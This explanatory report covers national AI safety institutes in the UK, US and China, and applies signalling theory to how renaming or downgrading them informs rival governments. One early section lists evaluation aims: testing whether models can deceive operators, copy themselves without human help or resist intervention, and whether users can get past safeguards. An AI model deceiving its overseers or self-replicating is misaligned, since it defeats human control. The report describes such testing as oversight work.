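# Creating, renaming and downgrading national AI safety institutes as signals between rival governments

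## What national AI safety institutes are and why governments founded them

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or works to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023, and other countries followed, including China in February 2025. The institutes are small and much of their work is technical, but their standing can matter abroad. Governments have since renamed some of them and weakened at least one, and officials in a rival government may take such a change as evidence of how much the government that made it cares about safety.

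The institutes' names have changed often enough to be confusing. The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*. The US institute, an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began as the AI Safety Institute. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

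"Super intelligence" in that last name is a new term for artificial intelligence, not a new kind of machine. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers everything that federal law already defined as AI, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

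### Frontier AI and model evaluation

Most of the institutes in this report focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines these as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also includes narrower systems with similarly harmful abilities. The frontier moves as models improve, so a leading model of 2023 is no longer part of it three years later. An institute that stops receiving new models will soon be studying old ones.

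Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, set out four areas to test. Testers would find out whether a model makes an attacker more capable, for example in hacking, chemistry or biology. They would attack its safeguards, by hand and with automated tools, to learn how easily a determined user could get past them. They would examine effects on society, such as biased outputs, psychological harm or damage to democratic institutions. To assess the risk of losing control of a system, they would test whether it can deceive its operators, copy itself without human help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

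The same ministers acknowledged that testing has limits. Evaluators can underestimate a system, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that the ability is absent. The UK institute would therefore never certify a model as "safe". The government hoped testing would give early warning of the worst risks and help officials and companies make better-informed decisions.

### Three jobs, and no power to compel

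An institute usually tests models, does research, and represents its country in dealings with foreign counterparts. Few institutes give these three jobs equal weight.

The UK institute committed to testing new models before and after release. The US institute chairs a taskforce on national security testing, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce began with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological dangers as well as cyberattacks. The US institute also examines other countries' models. Its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released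 in June 2026 with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) open to download.

Part of an institute's research is about testing itself, and some concerns "safety cases", structured arguments in which a developer explains why its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the United States, much of the effort has gone into voluntary standards. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, NIST gathered more than 280 companies, nonprofits and public bodies into a consortium to write guidelines for measuring AI.

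The third job was at first broader than diplomacy, and British ministers described it as exchanging information among companies, academics, the public and other governments. They also had the UK institute host the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The American version is more openly national. NIST describes the task as representing US interests and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

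Neither the UK nor the US institute can force a developer to do anything. The UK institute is not a regulator, has no say over whether a company releases a model, and relies on companies to share information voluntarily. A week before he renamed the US institute, Lutnick said of checks on models that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The US institute also works through voluntary agreements. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that it reached new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 on testing models before release. Either institute can therefore test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can download them.

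### The founding at Bletchley Park

In early November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the former codebreaking centre north of London. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a British AI safety institute a week earlier, on 26 October, as his technology secretary told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan 2023). The institute formally launched on 2 November, the summit's last day. It took over the staff and chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a testing team. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government described this as putting that team "on a permanent footing". The taskforce had originally been called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and its purpose stayed the same through each change, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National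 Institutions for AI Safety*.

A day earlier, on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris told an audience in London that she and President Biden "have established" a US institute (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). But the US Department of Commerce wrote in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it "will establish" the institute through NIST. The American institute was therefore still a plan, while the British had renamed a team that was already working. Harris also said that developers would have to give the government their safety test results, but she presented that duty as part of an order Biden had issued earlier in the week, separately from the institute.

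According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), some fiercely opposed inviting China to the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, but Beijing sent a delegation of academics under a vice minister of science and technology. Wu Zhaohui spoke for China in the opening plenary session. The Star's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023) reports that China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in agreeing to the summit's declaration. The signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. That same week, the US Commerce Department promised that the US institute would work with its counterparts in "ally and partner nations", a narrower group. China was not a member of the international network of institutes when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024.

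The main reason governments gave for founding these institutes was that they knew too little about the most advanced AI models. Most testing took place inside the leading AI companies, with no common standard, and outsiders could not check the results. Sunak's government said it wanted to stop developers "marking their own homework". It also argued that some tests, such as those involving weapons, need secret knowledge that only a state holds. The Center for AI Safety linked the institutes to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to steer while it is young and its harms are unknown, but hard to change by the time those harms are clear. An institute that gathers evidence early shortens the time before the harms are understood.

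Governments also had motives other than safety. British ministers wrote in the founding paper that the institute would make the country a global hub for safety research, deepen its stake in a "strategically important technology" and speed up the adoption of AI at home. The US Commerce Department spoke of American leadership. These reasons could have been enough for a government to found an institute even if it worried little about catastrophe.

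### New offices and networks

The UK and the US each created a new government office, while Canada, France, India and China linked existing institutions under a shared mandate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws this contrast and defines an institute broadly enough to cover both designs, as a government-backed organisation with responsibility for reducing AI risks. The definition also covers both institutes that deal chiefly with present harms, such as privacy violations, bias or abusive images, and those that deal chiefly with catastrophic risks.

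The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a borderline case. It brings together eight universities, laboratories and research centres, some of them under government ministries. Singer and colleagues judge that its leaders credibly claim the state's support, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Several members evaluated models before the association existed, but in mid-2025 the association itself showed few signs of doing so, and its main function was to represent China abroad. It is therefore a counterpart to the British and American institutes much more in the third job, international representation, than in the first, model evaluation.

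An institute's design affects what outsiders can observe. A separate office has its own director and budget, and outsiders can see if either disappears. The US institute's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A network's researchers mostly stay on the payroll of their home institutions, so a government can launch a network without hiring anybody, and it can become inactive without anyone losing a job.

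### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

In English, "safety" suggests protection from accidents and unintended harm, while "security" suggests protection from attackers and enemies. Mandarin uses one word, 安全 (*ānquán*), for both. It means "security" in 国家安全, the ordinary term for "national security", but CnAISDA translates it as "safety" in its own Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. DigiChina translates the full name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development first, while the official English name puts safety first.

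The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and context often shows which is meant. At the AI summits it clearly meant "AI safety". Inside China it keeps both meanings, and it is also politically important because Xi Jinping regularly speaks of balancing 安全 against development. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that belongs to CnAISDA, published a framework for "AI security" in 2018, before today's AI safety community formed. The ideas in that framework do not correspond neatly to what a British or American researcher means by safety.

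Because Chinese uses 安全 for both "safety" and "security", institutes' names are a poor basis for comparison across languages. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, English readers saw the change at once. The plainest Chinese translation uses 安全 in both names, so Chinese readers miss the change unless the translator adds a note. Similarly, a Chinese body can appear to Western readers as a "safety" or a "security" organisation depending on who translated its name. On its early English website, CnAISDA offered dialogue with "AI security research institutions", evidently meaning the safety institutes. The distinction was not firm in English either, since the British institute's founding paper of 2023 placed both safety and security within its scope.

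### The moves in order

The last rows of the table include a plan to move US officials to the White House. Reuters relayed the report from the news site The Information, and CNA published the Reuters story as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

| Date | Country | Move | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 2023 | United States | Vice President Harris announces the AI Safety Institute | White House |
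| 2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | The government launches the AI Safety Institute | UK government |
| November 2024 | Ten founding members | The international network first meets, in San Francisco | DigiChina |
| February 2025 | China | Eight institutions launch CnAISDA alongside the Paris AI summit | Singer and colleagues |
| February 2025 | United Kingdom | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Longterm Wiki |
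| 3 June 2025 | United States | Lutnick announces the change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| April 2026 | United States | CAISI's new director loses the post within days; his successor resigns some months later | ABC News |
| May 2026 | United States | CAISI agrees with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release | ABC Color |
| 29 May 2026 | United States | NIST drops "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium | MeriTalk |
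| August 2026 | United States | Congress begins asking why CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems | ABC News |
| 29 September 2026 | United States | President Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" | Mondaq |
| 12 October 2026 | United States | Reuters, using the name CAISSI, relays a reported plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House | CNA |
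| 8 November 2026 | United States | The Associated Press reports that a White House office has CAISSI officials reporting to it informally | ABC News |

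## When a change to an institute counts as a signal

The moves in the table above range from a new name to the loss of a director. A rival government cannot see the motives behind them, so it has to infer from the moves themselves how much the other government cares about the risks of advanced AI. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of inference since about 1970, mostly using job applicants and military threats as examples. Their basic result is that an act is evidence of a government's priorities only if governments with different priorities are not equally likely to do it, usually because the act is more burdensome for some governments than for others.

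Here, a "sincere" government gives AI safety high priority, and an "insincere" one only wants to look as if it does. Real governments fall somewhere between the two, and most employ people of both kinds.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), and later writers still use the distinction. A signal is something an actor does to change what others believe about it. An index is behaviour that reveals something about the actor because it is hard to fake, or because nobody staged it for the observer. According to a profile of his work, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis thought signals were easy to send, while indices took too much sacrifice, or were too much a part of the actor's make-up, to put on easily.

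A minister who announces a new institute at an international summit is sending a signal. If the institute later stops publishing reports and diplomats from a rival country notice, they have found an index, since officials seldom cancel reports to impress foreign governments. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence borrowed Jervis's terms but limited "index" to attributes that a person cannot alter, such as age. He included service records, because nobody can change the past. On that definition, the evaluations an institute has already published are also an index, because a government can stop adding to them but cannot retroactively produce reports it never wrote.

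Spence also noted that some attributes can be changed in principle but are fixed in practice, because changing them isn't worthwhile. His example was owning a house when applying for a loan. Legal powers over AI developers may work the same way, if no government would push a law through its legislature just to impress another government.

It is often unclear whether a government means a change to its institute as a signal. A government that renames its institute may be thinking only of voters, companies or its own legislators. Such a renaming is not strictly a signal to a rival, but it can still be an index. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and similarly notes that some signals are unintentional. Indices can also mislead, because a government that learns its rivals count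 its institute's staff can hire people for show.

### The separating condition

Spence's model explains why cost matters. An employer cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. An unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker is worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but productive people find it easier, so *y* units of it cost them *y*/2 and cost the others *y*. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Since the education raises an applicant's wage by 1, unproductive applicants will skip it if *y*\* is more than 1, and productive applicants will get it if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. So for any *y*\* between 1 and 2, only productive applicants get the education, and the employer's guess about each applicant is right. At *y*\* = 1.5, for instance, the education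 costs an unproductive applicant 1.5, which is more than the raise, and a productive applicant 0.75, which is less.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Let *B* be what a government gains if its rival believes that it takes safety seriously. The rival might feel less pressure to rush out its own models, for example, or might agree to exchange test results. A signal separates the two types of government when:

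cost to a sincere government ≤ *B* < cost to an insincere government

If *B* = 10 and an institute costs a sincere government 6 and an insincere one 14, the sincere government gains 4 by founding it and the insincere one would lose 4, so only the sincere government founds it. A rival that sees the institute can conclude that its founder is sincere. A change that costs each type 1, such as a new name, would leave both 9 ahead, so both would make it and the rival would learn nothing. Raising the cost doesn't help if it stays the same for both types. Both would found an institute that cost each of them 8, and neither would found one that cost each of them 12.

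An institute's salaries are the same for sincere and insincere governments, so any extra burden on an insincere one has to come from what the money buys. A sincere government values the tests it pays for, while an insincere one has no use for them and may also get findings that embarrass its leading companies or delay a model it wanted released. This suggests that independence, publication and legal powers distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones better than spending does, because they can work against a government that only wanted to appear cautious.

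Side benefits make it harder to separate sincere governments from insincere ones. Spence pointed out that education may bring returns other than wages, such as status, and that these belong in the applicant's calculation. An insincere government can want a research hub and faster adoption of AI, the benefits British ministers hoped for, as much as a sincere one does. If those benefits are worth 6 to it, the net cost of the institute in the example falls from 14 to 8, which is less than 10, so the insincere government founds an institute as well.

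Spence found other stable outcomes in which employers learn nothing from education. If employers require a certificate for a decent wage, and it is easy enough to get, everybody gets one. Employers still require the certificate even though it no longer distinguishes anyone. The same could happen with safety institutes. Once governments normally need an institute to join international meetings on AI safety, any government that wants to attend will found one whatever it thinks about safety, and only the absence of an institute will be informative.

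There may also be no useful signal available. Spence considered a case where people could buy education only in lumps of 1 or 3 units. Three units are too expensive even for productive applicants, and one unit doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Governments may have similarly limited options. A new name is too easy to adopt to distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones, a new law may be too difficult politically even for a sincere government, and there may be little in between.

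Spence's hiring model does not fully apply to governments. His employer hires many people, later finds out how productive they are, and corrects any mistaken beliefs. Spence also limited the model to signallers who are numerous and appear too rarely to build a reputation, whereas governments are few and permanent. A rival may never find out how sincere another government was, so it could misread an institute for years.

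### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists adapted this idea to relations between states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between leaders who sink costs and those who tie their hands. Leaders sink costs by doing something costly at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment, so that audiences at home will punish them if they don't follow through.

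In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classifies costly signals by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the sender does later, which gives four kinds of cost. CSET gave examples of each from AI policy, and the last column of the table extends the scheme to institutes.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | CSET's example from AI policy | A possible equivalent for an institute |
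| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | Building a secure laboratory |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Promising to publish every evaluation |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems | Paying salaries and running costs each year |
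| Reducible | At once, but it can offset the cost later, depending on what it does | Investments in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect | Training evaluators whom a future licensing scheme would need |

For institutes, installment costs probably matter most. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. Quek separates installments that the sender cannot escape from those it can stop paying. A sender who can stop paying needs something else to make the promise believable, such as a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A government can usually stop funding an institute, so a pledge of ten years' funding will do little to convince a sceptical rival unless a law requires the funding or breaking the pledge would embarrass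 the government. But each annual budget that the government renews is new evidence of its commitment.

An institute can also affect rivals without giving them evidence of its founder's sincerity. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as separate mechanisms through which international institutions may influence states. By the same reasoning, a law founding a national institute could bind later governments even if the founding was uninformative. Some acts both commit a state and signal its intentions. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled mobilisation as an act that sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the odds of winning a war. In that model states can sometimes bluff successfully, whereas in models with only one kind of cost they cannot. A funded institute also combines sunk costs with tied hands,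 so the clean separation in the numerical example above is a best case.

In December 2017 Quek tested how people read these costs in four online experiments, one for each kind of cost, with 1,707 American adults in all. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0. For reducible costs, a cost of 2 also made it more credible. If officials judge institutes in a similar way, a small office with a small budget may give the government that founds it no more credibility than a press release would.

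That is a big "if", because the participants were members of the public judging threats between unnamed countries. Quek does cite other research in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the public did. He also describes his earlier experiment, from 2016, which was less encouraging for the theory. Players with a strong resolve to fight were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, so the signal was informative. But the players on the other side did not use this information and were equally likely to give way whether or not they saw the signal.

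### Reassurance is harder than threatening

Most of this work is about threats, but a safety institute, if it is a message to a rival at all, is closer to reassurance. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) is a standard treatment of reassurance. Kydd argues that a state can reassure another by taking a cooperative step that would be too risky for a state that meant to exploit the other.

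Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk-cost signals, which require a sacrifice up front, would fail in the hardest case, where the United States is sure to gain overwhelming power. An aggressive state has more to gain from its rivals' trust than a restrained one, because it can exploit that trust later, so it will make any up-front sacrifice that a restrained state would make.

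In the separating condition, *B* now differs between the two types. Suppose trust is still worth 10 to the sincere government but 20 to the insincere one, which plans to race ahead while its rival slows down. Both now gain by creating the institute, which costs them 6 and 14, so the rival can conclude nothing from it. Patell and Guest discuss a much larger promise than creating a safety institute, and they think restraint becomes easier to demonstrate when adversaries are uncertain about what AI will make possible. But their objection also applies to institutes when a government expects to gain from its rival's caution.

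Patell and Guest also argue that effort is weak evidence of restraint if a government would have made it anyway. For example, more spending on research into getting AI models to follow their developers' specifications shows little restraint, because companies and governments want that research for their own reasons. The same applies to much of what a safety institute does. Any government that runs computer networks benefits from testing whether a model helps people attack them, even if it has no interest in slowing down.

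### A worked example with invented numbers

The separating condition deals in certainties, and a real observer has only probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.30 that a rival government gives AI safety high priority. She then sees the government make a move. If *h* is the chance that a high-priority government would make it, and *l* is the chance that a low-priority government would, her new probability is:

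0.30*h* / (0.30*h* + 0.70*l*)

| Move | *h* | *l* | New probability of high priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founds an institute without a budget | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Founds a funded body with legal powers | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Drops "safety" from an institute's name | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

In the first row, for instance, 0.30 × 0.90 is 0.27 and 0.70 × 0.70 is 0.49, and 0.27 divided by their sum is about 0.36. The analyst's estimate rises only slightly from 0.30 because most governments of either kind would have founded such an institute. The funded body raises her estimate much more, even though only half of high-priority governments would create one, because the ratio of *h* to *l* is 10 for the funded body and about 1.3 for the institute without a budget.

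A government's failure to found even an institute without a budget is also evidence. In that case the analyst uses 0.10 and 0.30, the probabilities of not founding one, in place of 0.90 and 0.70, and her probability drops to about 0.13. Not founding the institute is more informative than founding it, just as lacking Spence's worthless but compulsory certificate is more informative than having it.

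The renaming in the last row costs almost nothing, yet it lowers the analyst's probability from 0.30 to 0.18, only because the example assumes that low-priority governments are twice as likely to drop the word. If the word had gone out of fashion and both kinds of government were dropping it at the same rate, her probability would stay at 0.30. Anyone who reads a lot into a renaming is relying on a similar assumption and ought to be able to defend it.

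The effects of successive moves also combine. If the same government had first created the funded body with legal powers and later dropped "safety" from its name, the analyst's estimate would end at about 0.68, provided that each move is independent evidence. The renaming would reverse only a small part of the increase from the legal powers.

Her conclusions depend heavily on numbers she cannot measure. If low-priority governments created funded bodies with legal powers a quarter of the time, perhaps to control their own companies, the 0.81 would fall to 0.46. Few governments have founded AI safety institutes of any kind, so there is no long record from which to estimate how often this happens.

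### Institutional changes ranked by cost

Changes to an institute differ in how much an insincere government would lose by making them and in how easily a government can undo them. The order below, from smallest loss to largest, is a judgement based on the theory, not a measurement.

| What changes | Cost of granting it, for a government that only wants to look careful | How easily a government can reverse it |
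| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Almost none | Within days, by announcement |
| Mandate | Low if a minister writes it, and higher if staff then act on it | Easily, by a new instruction |
| Budget | Moderate, and small beside other spending on AI | At the next budget, or sooner if it withholds the money |
| Staff | Moderate in money, and higher if the experts are independent-minded | Quick to lose, slow to rebuild |
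| Publication | Little money, but a risk of embarrassing findings | Easy to stop quietly, but reports already published stay public |
| Access to models | Political capital with developers, who may resist | Easily, where access is voluntary |
| Legal basis | High, since it takes a legislature's time and creates powers that others may use | Slowly, usually by another law |

A change to an institute is a weaker signal if it is easy to reverse, because the government can undo it once nobody is watching. A government can keep a new name or mandate for one summit season and then drop it. This is harder with a statute, which normally lasts longer than the summit and sometimes longer than the government that passed it.

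Staffing and publication are useful signals even though neither needs much money, because an insincere government has reason to dislike both. Evaluators who could earn more at an AI company may leave if their work has no effect, and a report that finds a serious weakness in a national champion's model is awkward even if the institute has no power to act on it. A government can also dismiss a testing team in a week and then need years to replace it. When experienced evaluators leave and the government does not replace them, that is better evidence of its intentions than a change of mandate, even if the mandate gets more press attention.

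Access to unreleased models is the hardest item to interpret. Where access is voluntary, a new agreement reflects the companies' wishes as well as the government's. A company may agree because it fears regulation, wants government contracts, or finds the testing useful. A rival that uses access to judge the government's priorities will sometimes mistake the companies' priorities for the government's.

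Anybody can see a new name, but staff numbers, the depth of testing and the terms of access are often partly secret. Foreign observers are therefore likely to know most about the changes that cost a government least and so deserve the least weight. A government can also make several changes at once that point in different directions, such as raising an institute's budget while dropping "safety" from its name. CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and warns that the effects can be contradictory. By the ranking above, an observer should in that case give more weight to the budget than to the name.

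### Why a loss can inform more than a gain

Founding an institute makes a government look responsible, so even an insincere government has a motive to found one. Few governments would want other countries to see them as careless about AI risks, so a government that dismantles its institute is probably not doing so for a foreign audience. Actual dismantling is therefore closer to an index than to a signal.

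Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a high-priority government would cut most of its institute's staff and stop its publications with a probability of 0.05, and a low-priority government with a probability of 0.30. After seeing these cuts, an analyst who had put the probability that the government was high-priority at 0.30 would lower it to about 0.07. Founding the institute without a budget had raised it only to 0.36. But a gain can be more informative than a loss. Founding the funded body with legal powers raised the probability to 0.81, and its likelihood ratio of 10 is further from 1 than the ratio of one to six for these cuts.

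Losses also have innocent explanations. A government may be cutting its whole civil service, moving the work to another agency, or settling a quarrel between officials. If a high-priority government had a 0.20 probability of making the same cuts, the analyst's estimate that this government is high-priority would fall only to 0.22. So she needs to know whether the testing continued elsewhere and whether similar offices suffered similar cuts. A loss confined to the safety institute, with no successor for its work, is much stronger evidence than a loss that was part of general cuts.

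Timing raises another problem, which Patell and Guest call "type shift". The standard models assume that a state's underlying preferences stay fixed, but leaders and their aims change. When a government founds an institute at real expense, that is evidence about that government. After an election, its successor inherits the institute without having paid for it, so the old signal may reveal very little about the new leaders. If the successor then weakens the institute, a rival learns something about the successor but need not conclude that the founders were insincere. Renewed budgets and continued publication help because they show what the current government is willing to support.

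Observers may also overreact to bad news. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of costly signals in international relations, is about American "negativity bias", the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. If officials elsewhere share that tendency, downgrading an institute will alarm them more than the evidence warrants, and restoring it later will not fully undo the effect.

### Cheap talk can still carry information

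A well-known objection to the emphasis on cost is that messages which cost nothing can still be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that this can happen if the interests of sender and receiver partly align. In their model, the sender truthfully reports only a rough category, and the categories become finer as the two parties' interests get closer. When their interests are too far apart, the receiver can learn nothing from the message.

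A change that takes little effort, such as a new name, can still signal sincerity if being believed leads to something that only a sincere government wants. Suppose that a rival, once convinced of a government's sincerity, will propose joint safety testing. A sincere government values that at 10, while an insincere one finds it a nuisance and values it at –2. If the effort of renaming an institute takes 1 away from either value, the sincere government still gains 9 and the insincere one would lose 3. Only the sincere government has a reason to choose the new name, so the separating condition is met.

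A change to an institute can also be a signal because of the reaction it may provoke. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that costless threats can inform because states know it is dangerous to change how others see their intentions, and so make threats only when they are resolved enough to accept the danger. By analogy, a government that drops "safety" from its institute's name, knowing that a rival may respond by caring less about safety itself, shows that it is not very worried about that response. The inference works only if the government considered the rival's reaction, so it fails where ministers chose the name solely for an audience at home.

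Rival governments' interests in AI safety partly overlap, so cheap talk between them can be somewhat credible. Neither side wants an accident that spreads across borders or a terrorist using a model to make a weapon. But each would also like the other to slow down while it keeps going, so neither has a reason to be candid about whether it will slow down. An institute's name and mandate are therefore more believable as signals of concern about narrow shared dangers than of a general willingness to put safety ahead of speed.

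Renaming an institute is also a poor way for governments to exchange information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a finding by Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart that some information comes out only in conversation, after the other side has revealed something of its own. A renaming is a single public announcement with no opportunity for a reply, and a change from "safety" to "security" may not even show in Chinese. Regular meetings between institutes' staff would suit this kind of exchange better. Patell and Guest likewise see some value in sustained diplomacy. They consider it noisy evidence about a government's aims, but think a benign reading becomes more plausible when officials keep emphasising the same goals over time. They would still not rely on it alone when the stakes are high.

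## Founding an institute: China's AI Safety and Development Association

Singer and colleagues count ten jurisdictions that had launched a safety institute by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and people abroad had begun to ask who would speak for China. The founding of CnAISDA that month is hard to interpret because a government worried about catastrophic risk had reason to create such a body, but so did a government that only wanted to attend international meetings. To tell which motive was at work, a rival government would have to look at who wanted the association, what the Chinese state gave it, and what it did afterwards.

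### From Bletchley to the Third Plenum

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s. In 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms stating that AI should always stay under human control. But the government's immediate concern was what AI systems might produce, and its binding rules dealt mostly with online content. After the COVID-19 lockdowns it also wanted economic growth, and by mid-2023 it was giving AI development and safety equal emphasis.

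In 2023 Chinese scientists began issuing warnings about AI with foreign colleagues. In May several of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in October some of the most prominent signed an open letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action on frontier AI. Singer and colleagues trace the campaign for a Chinese institute to the Bletchley summit that November. The scientists were already concerned, and the summit gave them an institution to copy. Presumably they could also now appeal to officials who cared little about extinction, by pointing out that foreign governments had bodies with no Chinese equivalent to talk to.

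The idea of a Chinese national AI safety institute surfaced publicly in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the American researcher Max Tegmark spoke.

A month later it seemed to gain support from the party's leaders. The Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting at which the leadership sets out its economic and social plans for five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which risks the system should cover. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for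 research on "frontier safety technology". The decision did not require a national institute, but many observers expected one that would test frontier models domestically, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article by Singer and colleagues in AI Frontiers.

### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Several groups then tried to become China's institute. One launched in Shanghai in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" during a speech at the United Nations. CnAISDA later took that second name in Chinese. A website with the same Chinese name also existed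 by September, but it named no people or organisations. In early November, AI policy experts in Beijing were still telling DigiChina that nobody had announced a national institute.

No bidder won, and the government instead backed a network of eight institutions that included neither the Beijing institute nor the Shanghai one. Zeng still got a place, because he works at the academy's Institute of Automation, which is a member, and the association's website features him.

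Singer and colleagues think the network suited the Party because it avoided favoring one institution and kept the Party's options open. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, offers the less flattering explanation that China's research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and the government had not decided what it wanted. Either way, the government had not yet given anyone the job of supervising frontier AI, a role observers had inferred from the Third Plenum decision.

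CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but the speakers at the launch were mainly academics, with a few from state research bodies. More than 150 people registered on site, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The institute, part of Tsinghua University, helped organise the launch. Its report puts "development" before "safety" in the association's English name at the top but reverses the two words near the end. The organisers may not have settled the word order, so foreign readers can infer little from it.

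### Members and leading figures

Two of the eight members belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The table is based on descriptions by Singer and colleagues and by DigiChina.

| Member | What it is | Part in AI safety or in the association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing | Supplies the association's address, telephone number and best-known experts |
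| Peking University | University in Beijing | Founding member |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research centre | Brings researchers together and evaluates models |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | State-supported laboratory that trains its own models | Evaluates models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped to organise the Paris launch |
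| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Employs Zeng Yi |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank of the industry ministry | Evaluates models and collects companies' safety commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and service body of the industry ministry | Unclear |

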